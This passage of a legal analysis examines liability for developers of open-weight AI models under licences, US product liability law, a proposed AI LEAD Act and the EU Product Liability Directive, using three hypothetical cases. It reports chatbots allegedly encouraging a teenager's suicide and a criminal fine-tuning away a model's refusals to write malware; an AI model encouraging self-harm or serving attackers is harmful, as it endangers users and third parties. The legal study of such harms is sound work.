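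These clauses have limits even between the developer and a licensee. In City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007), a mother signed a release so that her disabled daughter could attend a summer camp, where the girl drowned. California's highest court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. California law also governs Meta's Llama 3.2 licence. A developer might be grossly negligent if it knew its model often encouraged suicide and published it without telling anyone, but an ordinary oversight in testing probably would not qualify.

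Consumer law also limits disclaimers. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all American states have adopted for sales of goods, a clause excluding damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair. It is doubtful that the Code applies to model weights released for free. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term may be unfair if it limits a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. These rules protect universities and companies less than they protect consumers. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

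An injured third party does not need any of these exceptions, because a licensee who accepts a disclaimer gives up some of their own claims, not anyone else's. A developer cannot use its licence to defeat the claim of someone who never accepted it, just as Lexmark could not enforce its contract against refillers who had not signed it. Apache 2.0 limits its exclusion to liability "to You", meaning the licensee.

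A downstream actor, such as a hospital, might ask the people it serves to waive claims against both itself and the developer. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), a university hospital had required a patient to release it from liability for negligence before it would admit him. California's highest court refused to enforce the release because a person who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. A court might well view a release that also covers the developer with the same suspicion.

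### Making the user pay

The Llama 3.2 licence requires users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its losses from claims that other people bring over the users' own use or distribution of the model. If an injured person wins damages from the developer, the developer must still pay, but it can then try to recover the money from the user.

A licence clause that requires the user to indemnify the developer may be valuable when the user is a large company with insurance. Even then, the developer has to prove that the user accepted the licence. American courts also often require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, and a general reference to third-party claims may not be clear enough.

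An indemnity is close to worthless against a user who is anonymous or has no money. Both problems are more likely with open weights than under an ordinary commercial contract, because the developer usually does not check who is downloading the weights or whether they could pay. The developer could require identification and insurance first, but then the weights would no longer be available for anyone to download.

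### What a list of forbidden uses proves

A list of forbidden uses can still affect a negligence claim by someone who never accepted it, though how much it helps the developer depends partly on who caused the harm. A hospital that reads a ban on medical advice has a reason to stop, or at least to ask questions. If it goes ahead anyway, the developer can argue that it had warned the hospital and could reasonably expect a professional institution to heed the warning. The developer can also point to industry practice, since Henderson and Lemley report that attaching such restrictions is now considered good practice. A developer without them might look less careful than its competitors.

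An injured person can also use the licence's list of banned uses to show that the developer expected the misuse. A developer that forbids people to write malware with its model can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen this use. The list may also show that the developer recognised a danger and did little about it. Henderson and Lemley report that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even though their terms restricted such uses. A lawyer for an injured patient could ask why the developer banned the use in the licence but did not train the model to refuse it.

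A developer can fairly argue that listing prohibited uses in a licence doesn't prove it foresaw a particular danger in its model. Many companies publish very similar lists, which may show only a general awareness that people misuse AI. Judges may also hesitate to penalise a developer for such warnings, since that would encourage developers to say less.

Listing prohibited uses in the licence probably hurts the developer's case only modestly. The legal question is what a reasonable developer would have expected, and a victim can prove that without the list, from published research or earlier crimes such as WormGPT. The list also helps the developer only modestly when the wrongdoer is a criminal, because telling a criminal not to commit a crime does little to protect the victim.

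US federal courts generally do not let an injured person prove negligence by showing that the defendant took safety measures after the injury. If a developer adds a ban on self-harm content to its next licence after a teenager is hurt, the new wording usually cannot be used to prove that the old version was careless. This rule does not cover a ban that was already in the licence at release.

### The licence in the three cases

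In Case A, the family did not misuse the model. A ban on promoting self-harm targets users who ask for such material, so it gives the developer little basis for blaming this family. If the parent clicked "I accept", the disclaimer might affect the parent's own claim for medical bills, subject to consumer law and the rule on gross negligence, but it would not bind the teenager. American states differ on whether a parent can waive a child's future claims even by signing a release expressly for the child, and this parent signed no such release. Read literally, an indemnity like Meta's could require the parent to reimburse the developer for damages paid to the parent's own child, though a court would have strong reasons to refuse to enforce it that way.

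The outcome in Case B depends more on the choice of licence. If the developer had used Stable Diffusion's RAIL, which bans medical advice, the university would probably have broken it. It would not have broken the MIT licence or Apache 2.0. Meta's policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, but licensed doctors were using this model, so the university may have complied. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the university had ignored a warning. Permission to modify the model can also matter under EU product liability law. An indemnity could be valuable because a university can often pay, although state law limits the ability of many American public universities to give open-ended ones. The patient can still sue the developer, whatever the university signed.

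In Case C, the criminal broke the licence's ban on cyberattacks and may also have infringed copyright by training away the model's refusals, if copyright protects the weights. To enforce the licence, the developer has to find the criminal, who may have downloaded the model from someone else's page and never accepted its terms. The developer would probably recover nothing under an indemnity, since the criminal may have no money and insurers generally do not cover deliberate crimes. The company that lost its data and equipment never agreed to the licence's disclaimer. It can use the ban on cyberattacks as evidence that the developer saw the danger, though that alone would not prove negligence.

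## Are freely released weights a product under American product liability law?

A developer's licence does not bind strangers, but a stranger still needs a legal claim against the developer. New York's highest court removed the main obstacle to such claims for people injured by physical goods in MacPherson v. Buick (1916). MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Another company had made the wheel, and Buick had not inspected it. Buick argued that it owed care only to its own customer, the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that if a thing is likely to endanger people when carelessly made, its maker owes care to anyone it expects to use the thing without testing it again.

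Buick was held liable even though it had no control over the car when the wheel broke, but MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), California's highest court held the maker of a home power tool liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and most states now have some form of strict product liability. A person hurt by an open-weight model might well prefer a strict liability claim. But such a claim is available only against a business that commercially distributes a product, and a developer that gives away a file of numbers can argue that the distribution is not commercial and that the file is not a product.

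### What counts as a defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in a glass bottle. A design defect affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or to warn of a foreseeable danger. Every intact copy of a model's weights is identical, so claims about a model will mostly concern its design or its warnings. A corrupted download would be closer to a manufacturing defect.

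Courts mainly use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare the design's dangers with its benefits. California's jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the injured person has proved that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Jurors there consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what it would have cost. Many other states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

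Ramakrishnan points out that the risk-utility test and the rules on warnings are close to negligence, although lawyers call product liability "strict". He also worries that these rules direct jurors' attention to the finished product and away from how the company made, tested and safeguarded it. This could matter a good deal for open weights, because the most effective precaution might have been to keep the model on the developer's servers. Hosting is arguably a different way of supplying the same model rather than an alternative design, so a jury that looks only for a better-trained model could overlook the decision to publish the weights.

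### Product or information?

Many judges start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but do not have to. It defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use. Other things, such as electricity, also qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

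In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the book's American publisher. The court reasoned that strict liability covers the book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, because the threat of liability without fault could discourage people from sharing ideas. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might also be a product, though it did not have to decide that question.

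Weights resemble the chart more than the encyclopedia in one respect, because people download them to run them rather than to read them for their ideas. But a language model produces words, and in Case A those words cause the harm, as the encyclopedia's words did to the mushroom pickers.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly encouraged him to do it. The company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. The judge held that the app is a product as long as the alleged defect lies in its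 design and not in ideas or expressions within it, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of the underlying language model, a component of the app.

The case never reached a jury because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with similar lawsuits. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The judge then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case therefore leaves only one trial judge's ruling, made before anyone had proved anything, and other courts need not follow it.

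Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal judge in California treated some features of the platforms as products, while a state judge in California refused to treat the platforms as products but let negligence claims continue. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the families in the federal litigation chose to challenge endless feeds, notifications and the lack of age checks rather than what other users had posted. Ramakrishnan concludes that the status of AI models and other software is still unsettled.

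This strategy is harder to use against the developer of an open-weight model. Published weights have no sign-up page, age check or notifications, because whoever builds an app around the model decides on those. The injured person therefore has to find the defect in the model's trained behaviour, which is closer to the "expressions" that the judge in *Garcia* excluded. They can reasonably reply that training a model to agree with its users is a design choice that affects millions of different conversations, whereas the mushroom book's publisher distributed one fixed text. A court that accepts software as a product will probably accept weights too, and then have to decide whether the complaint concerns the training or the words the model produced.

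### Is a free release commercial?

Section 1 of the Restatement applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", so it can cover a business that gives its products away. Under section 20, commercial distributors include businesses that provide products to promote either their use or some other commercial activity. A company that hands out free shampoo samples, for example, can be liable for a defective one even though the recipient paid nothing.

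Ramakrishnan applies this to a case very like Case A, in which the developer has not tested its model properly. If the developer released the model for commercial advantage, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies, but not clearly. The developer might, for example, want to "commoditize the complement", which means making something free so that people buy more of what goes with it. A chipmaker might give away models because people need chips to run them. If the developer had no commercial motive, Ramakrishnan thinks the release is almost certainly not a commercial distribution, so only a negligence claim remains.

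On this view, liability for the same defect could depend on who published the weights. Z.AI sells access to models it also gives away, so the free copies help advertise its business, much like the shampoo. The Swiss public consortium that published its national model has a much better argument that it is not in the business of distributing products. A company that publishes a model mainly to impress researchers it hopes to hire falls in between, and judges have little guidance on such cases.

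Requiring a commercial motive makes an injured teenager's rights depend on the developer's business plan, which may seem strange. Courts could drop the requirement, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would also affect people further down the chain, because product liability covers everyone who distributes a defective product, not only its maker. He imagines a hobbyist who builds a free app on an open model. The model gives users information about nearby tall buildings even when they have shown clear signs of being suicidal. If the developer's motive no longer matters, the hobbyist's presumably doesn't either, so the hobbyist would be strictly liable for the developer's mistake. Judges could create an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

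The usual reasons for strict liability also apply only partly to free models. In a 2021 case against Amazon, a California appeals court asked whether the defendant could help make the product safer, whether it might be the only business the injured person could recover damages from, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation. A developer influences how safe its model is. It may also be the only defendant worth suing, since a hobbyist who downloaded the model may have no money. But a developer that gives its model away cannot pass on the cost of injuries through the model's price. If it has a related business, it can recover the cost there, which is a decent reason for the distinction Ramakrishnan draws.

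### When someone has changed the model

Even if weights are a product and the release was commercial, the defect must have existed when the developer released them. Three defences rest on this requirement, and foreseeability affects each differently.

The component-parts rule protects the supplier of a sound part that someone else builds into a dangerous whole. In O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), the family of a sailor who died of a cancer caused by asbestos sued companies that had made pumps and valves for a warship. The asbestos was in insulation and replacement parts made by other companies. California's highest court ruled that the pump and valve makers were not liable merely because they could foresee that the Navy would use asbestos with their equipment. A supplier is liable if its own part was defective and contributed to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating the dangerous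 combination.

The US Supreme Court was somewhat less protective of manufacturers in Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), a similar dispute under maritime law. It held that a manufacturer must warn about a part someone else adds if the product requires that part, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger. The Court rejected a duty to warn about every foreseeable addition. A general-purpose model does not require anyone to fine-tune it on medical records, so even this rule would probably not help the patient in Case B.

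Three New York decisions on substantial alteration correspond closely to the removal of a model's safeguards. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The maker knew that the factory altered its machines in this way, but New York's highest court held that it did not have to design a gate nobody could defeat. In Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986), however, the same court let a worker pursue a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard came off easily, because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately built it to work without the guard. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed, the court held that a maker may have to warn people about removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design.

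A developer would compare its model to the moulding machine, because it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and someone else removed the refusals. The injured person would compare the model to the forklift, because the developer published the weights so that people could change them and knew that they could remove the refusals for little money. Courts in several other states would focus less on who made the change and more on whether the maker could have foreseen it. That approach is worse for developers, who would struggle to argue that such a change was unforeseeable.

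Misuse is a defence only when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the owner of the buildings sued companies that made the kind of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies in 1999. It reasoned that the fertiliser was safe when it left the companies, that the bombers had turned it into something else, and that the companies should not have been expected to foresee the attack. Developers can make the first two arguments, but the third is weaker for them because criminals have already built tools such as WormGPT on open models, and developers test for this kind of misuse themselves.

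### What Congress might change

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products, would resolve several of these disputes. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court.

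| | Law in most states today | Under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model a product? | Unsettled | Yes, if it counts as an "artificial intelligence system" |
| Does a free release count? | Probably only with a commercial motive | Probably yes, because a developer need not be a seller and the bill covers "sale or distribution" |
| Unexpected behaviour | Courts have to fit it into existing kinds of defect | Part of the model's design, as are the choice of training data and the testing |
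| Harm covered | Mainly injury and damage to property | Also financial, reputational and psychological harm |
| Disclaimers | Can limit a licensee's own claims | Unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability |
| Developer out of reach or insolvent | The injured person looks for another defendant | Whoever used or operated the model can be liable in the developer's place |

The bill would still protect a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But a change meets that definition only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it when the model left its control. A developer that releases weights under the MIT licence authorises every kind of change, so it would have trouble arguing that any fine-tuning was a substantial modification. It might remain strictly liable for versions it has never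 seen. The drafters could fix this with a few words if they did not intend it. As written, the bill would give developers a reason to use restrictive licences even where they cannot enforce them.

The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before making a model available there. An American hospital or hosting company that used a Chinese model could have to pay if an injured person could not reach the developer. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier.

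The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced in late August 2026. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rules in a nearly 300-page draft in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes liability without fault for developers, and for deployers who substantially modify a system.

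Proposals since then have focused on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability over hacking for agents' developers and operators (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It is unclear how such laws would apply to open weights, because a copy running on a criminal's computer may no longer be the developer's agent in any ordinary sense.

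The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, though experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that go wrong (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that include company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Until one of these proposals passes, state law governs the three example cases.

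### Product liability in the three cases

The teenager in Case A has the best product claim. Under settled law, the teenager can sue without having dealt with the developer, and the developer has no modification defence because nobody altered the model. The remaining issues are unsettled. A court that follows *Garcia* would probably treat the weights as a product if the teenager's lawyers challenge how the model was trained rather than particular sentences it produced. They would also have to show that the release was commercial and, in many states, that a reasonable alternative design existed. A rival model of similar ability that handles such conversations safely would be good evidence of such a design. If a non-commercial consortium had published the model, the product claim would probably fail, leaving the teenager with a negligence claim.

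Under fairly well settled law, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for a defect that someone else introduced, but in Case B nobody knows in advance whether the university's fine-tuning caused the wrong diagnosis. Experts could investigate this more easily than in most product cases, because they can download the original weights and give them the same patient's records. If only the fine-tuned version makes the mistake, the developer should defeat a design-defect claim. If both versions make it, the patient can argue that the defect was there at release, and the developer will reply that it never designed the model for diagnosis and expected a hospital to test it first. *MacPherson* supports that reply, because Cardozo made the maker's duty depend on its expecting people to use the product without new tests. The patient might still have a warning claim if the developer knew that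 ordinary fine-tuning could make the model less reliable and left that risk out of the model card. The developer would also be in a weaker position if it had helped the university adapt the model.

The company in Case C would probably lose, though courts have not decided a case like it. In New York, the design claim would probably fail under *Robinson* unless the judge saw the model as more like the forklift. In a state that asks only whether the change was foreseeable, the company could argue that it was. But it would still have to show that the refusals were defectively designed, and no developer yet knows how to make them permanent. The company may also be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that a hosted model's records can help a victim prove this, while the developer has no such records for a downloaded copy. Product liability covers equipment damage, but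 courts disagree about whether destroyed data counts as property.

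## How does the European Union's new product liability law treat released weights?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Its definition of a product includes software, and it covers products that a business supplies free of charge. In Europe, this largely settles whether a model is a product and whether giving it away counts as commercial distribution, which American courts are still working out.

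The directive also ties liability to the control that developers give up when they publish weights. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after release if it still controls the product, and it usually has a defence if it does not. But the directive defines control so broadly that a developer might legally retain it over copies it cannot see or reach.

### Where and when the new rules apply

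A directive sets out what national law must achieve, and each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write this one into its own law. Several look set to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's justice ministry closed comments on its draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

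If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It is unclear whether they cover weights that a developer published in 2025 and that people still download in 2027. The directive defines placing on the market as *first* making a product available in the Union. If the product is the file the developer uploaded, it was placed on the market in 2025 and the 1985 directive still applies, though lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under that directive. If each downloaded copy is a separate product, like each kettle from a production line, the new rules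 cover a copy downloaded in 2027.

EU product safety law generally applies to individual items rather than model lines, which favours treating each copy of the weights separately. But a factory has to make every kettle, while the developer does nothing when someone downloads a file that has been online for two years. The directive's time limit also counts against separate treatment. Most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, because the legislators thought unlimited liability unreasonable. If every download started a new ten-year period, a developer that posted one file could face claims for as long as people kept downloading it.

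If a developer publishes a substantially changed version after 8 December, the new rules apply to that version. Recitals 39 and 40 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat a substantially modified product as a new product, even if the only change is a software update. Recitals explain the directive's articles and guide judges, but they are not binding.

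### Are weights software or information?

The directive does not define software. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example and applies to software whether it is on the user's device or in the cloud. It notes that software can cause damage "through its execution". But it excludes information, such as the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software".

Weights are not clearly either software or information. Nobody wrote them as source code, and they do nothing until a program loads them, so a developer could compare them to an e-book, which also needs an app to open it. The blog KI-Codex reports that a commentator named Brenner treats source code as information but executable code as a product. Weights are closer to executable code, because people download them to run them and hardly anyone could learn anything by reading them. According to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised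 German Product Liability Act*, Germany's draft law left "software" undefined so that it could cover later technology, and its drafters meant to include AI systems. A court that excluded weights would have to hold that an AI system is software but the part that determines its behaviour is not.

Even a court that took this view could treat weights as a component, which the directive defines to include intangible items. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of a car that hits someone because of a faulty AI model in its driving system. The injured person could claim from both the carmaker and the model's developer.

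Developers may also argue that a model's answers are information. In a 2021 case, a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had a painful reaction after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. Bertuzzi calls this a much simpler case than one about an AI model. Unlike a newspaper, which prints sentences a columnist has already written, a model produces new ones each time it runs. According to KI-Codex, an AI system's answer is not itself a product, but it can be a symptom of a defect in the software. This reasoning gives the teenager in Case A a better argument than the mushroom pickers had against the publisher of their encyclopedia.

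### When free weights fall outside the directive

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. To use this exclusion, a developer has to show that its weights are free and open source and that their release was not commercial.

Recital 14 describes open-source licences as ones that allow "anyone" to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 do this. Stable Diffusion's RAIL and the Llama 3.2 licence both ban certain uses, and the Llama licence also requires the largest companies to ask for permission, so weights released under either may fall outside the exclusion. A charity could therefore lose the exclusion's protection by banning dangerous uses of its model. A court might overlook a narrow ban, since recitals are not binding, but that would stretch the meaning of "anyone".

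The recital also refers to openly shared source code. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training code and data, so an injured person could argue that even MIT-licensed weights are not open source. The developer could reply that the AI Act treats a model as open source if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and its licence is permissive enough. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that definition in a product liability case.

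For most companies, the harder condition to meet will be that the release was not commercial. The directive covers supply in the course of business "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Posting software on an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, and under recital 14, non-profit organisations are presumed to act outside business. But charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Under recital 26, products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign also count as commercial supply.

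None of these examples quite matches a company like Z.AI, which gives away weights and sells access to the same models. An injured person could argue that the downloads advertise the paid service, as a free sample does. That argument seems stronger than the company's possible defense that it earns nothing from a download. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably falls outside the exclusion because the business context matters more than the price, though he isn't certain. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also treats using free software to make money from other services as a sign of commercial activity.

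A company that builds a product on released weights can be liable for a defect in them even when the developer who released them is not. Suppose a public consortium publishes a model without any commercial purpose, and a start-up builds it into a paid app that advises people on their medicines. A fault in the model leads the app to give advice that poisons a customer. Under recital 15, the customer can claim from the start-up but not from the consortium, because only the start-up placed a product on the market. Michot and Kristensen (2026) read the directive the same way in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*. The start-up could have tested the free model or chosen another, and it could use its revenue to buy insurance.

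Many open-weight models come from outside Europe, and the directive lets an injured person sue businesses that are easier to reach than a foreign developer. If the developer has no base in the Union, the importer is liable as well. If the injured person cannot identify a business in the Union higher up the supply chain, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. A European company that repackages Chinese weights for its customers may well be an importer. When a family downloads the weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer other than the developer.

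### Defects and foreseeable misuse

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Under recital 31, this includes some misuse, such as a distracted machine operator's mistakes or the behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the model card. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

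Criminal misuse is harder to bring within the directive. Recital 46 limits reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing malware with a modified model is predictable but not lawful. An injured person could object that this recital concerns the burden of proof, and that under recital 55 a manufacturer stays fully liable when a hacker exploits a security flaw in its product. But a security flaw, such as one that lets a burglar open a smart lock by phone, harms the people who rely on the product. The criminal in Case C instead used the model as a tool against someone else, and it is less obvious that the public is entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to be useless to criminals.

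The law also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely, though the developer can try to rebut this. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna whom Bertuzzi interviewed, called the presumption rule a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will use it.

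Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Pointing to a safer rival model would therefore help an injured person's claim less in Europe than in many American states.

### Manufacturer's control, step by step

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product if it changes the product, adds a component, or "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates. Several other articles set out the consequences.

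| | Developer has control after release | Developer has no control after release |
|---|---|---|
| Date for judging the product's safety (Article 7(2)(e)) | The day control ends | The day of release |
| Someone substantially modifies the product and supplies it or puts it to use (Article 8(2)) | That person does not become a manufacturer under this rule | That person becomes a manufacturer |
| The defect arises after release (Articles 11(1)(c) and 11(2)) | Liable if the cause is software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control | Not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose later |
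| Nobody could have discovered the defect (Article 11(1)(e)) | The defence also takes account of what science learns while control lasts | The defence depends on what science knew at release |
| The defect existed at release | Liable | Liable |

Suppose a developer's model is reasonably safe in January and begins to encourage self-harm in March. If the developer hosts the model and caused the fault with a bad update, it cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe in January. If it published the weights and somebody else's fine-tuning caused the fault, it can use that defence, provided that it did not control the change. But if the January weights already encouraged self-harm, the defence is unavailable even though the developer gave up control, because it placed a defective product on the market.

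The defence for undiscoverable defects is narrow because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the developer knew. Member states may also restrict it. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it for most products.

A developer may still control unmodified weights after publishing them. Under recital 19, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and a developer can always post a new version where it posted the old one. Bertuzzi reports that a model counts as under its developer's control while it still receives updates. Scévole de Cazotte, of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, told him that this idea of control ignores how differently people deploy and use software.

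The developer of an open-weight model can reasonably argue that posting new weights, unlike updating the software on a phone, doesn't change the copies people already have. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old weights would also have to repeat that work on the new ones. Recital 51 also rules out liability for a missing update when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, such as when the owner ignores an update the manufacturer supplied. It adds that the directive creates no duty to provide updates. These points help a developer that posts a repaired version more than they help one that knows of a dangerous flaw and could post a repair but doesn't.

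Being able to post updates should not make a developer liable for every later change. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, objected that the wording of the government's bill went too far on this point. In comments published by the Bundestag, it argued that a manufacturer loses the defence for later defects only if the particular cause of the defect is within its control. On this view, a developer that can post updates may be liable for failing to provide a safety update, but a stranger's fine-tuning is a separate cause, and the injured person needs a separate reason to attribute it to the developer.

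### Does an open licence authorise every modification?

Under Article 4(5), a modification, even a substantial one, is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. The MIT licence expressly permits anyone to modify the work. Read literally, Article 4(5) could therefore keep every fine-tuned version of an MIT-licensed model within the developer's control.

Under this reading, the developer could not use the defence for later defects even if fine-tuning it had never heard of made the model dangerous. The person who did the fine-tuning would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), because that rule applies only to changes outside the original manufacturer's control. Developers would benefit from forbidding modifications they cannot prevent, as they would under the American AI LEAD Act.

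Several points support the literal reading. The article mentions authorisation, and a licence grants authorisation. Recital 18 lists some conduct that does not amount to consent, such as making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. Express permission goes further than any of these, and the list concerns adding components to a product, not modifying the product itself. A company that encourages fine-tuning because it wants customers to build on its models also benefits from those modifications, so making it share the risk is not absurd.

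The opposite reading is that a manufacturer has control only if it consents to a particular modification, or at least to a particular person's work. The recitals' examples all fit this reading. In one, the maker of a smart home appliance agrees that another company will supply the appliance's updates. In another, a television maker presents someone else's video app as part of its television. Each manufacturer knows what another business is adding and adopts it as part of its own product. An open licence is closer to a decision not to object. It removes a copyright claim the developer might otherwise have had against people who change the weights, and under recital 18, failing to prohibit something does not show consent.

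Article 8(2) also supports the narrower reading. Its purpose is to make whoever rebuilds a product liable for the result. If an open licence put every change within the original developer's control, the rule would hardly ever apply to open-source software, although few products are modified so often. This argument is limited because many modifiers would still be manufacturers on other grounds, such as companies that sell a fine-tuned model under their own name and organisations that develop a product for their own use. Injured people could therefore still sue many of them under the literal reading, but the original developer would always lose a defence.

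The narrower reading is probably right, since "control" is an odd word to use for a developer that does not know a modification exists. But the other view is plausible enough under the wording that a cautious company should not rely on winning. No court has applied the directive yet. reuschlaw's *The Product Liability Directive in German law* describes the German rule as covering people who modify a product "without the manufacturer's consent". That phrase fits the literal reading, but it is part of a short description of who counts as a manufacturer and does not settle what a developer consents to by using an open licence. Bertuzzi expects liability to depend heavily on how courts interpret control and substantial modification.

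Judges look first to product safety rules to decide whether a modification is substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A developer that records every kind of fine-tuning it expects might therefore make it harder to show that a modification was substantial.

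Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, examine how the AI Act and liability law apply to modified general-purpose models. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they classify minor fine-tuning, giving a model new standing instructions, and connecting it to a collection of documents as insubstantial changes. They classify extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and removing safeguards as substantial. This division is workable, but the amount of training is a poor guide to the danger because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

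### Other people's mistakes, disclaimers and claims based on fault

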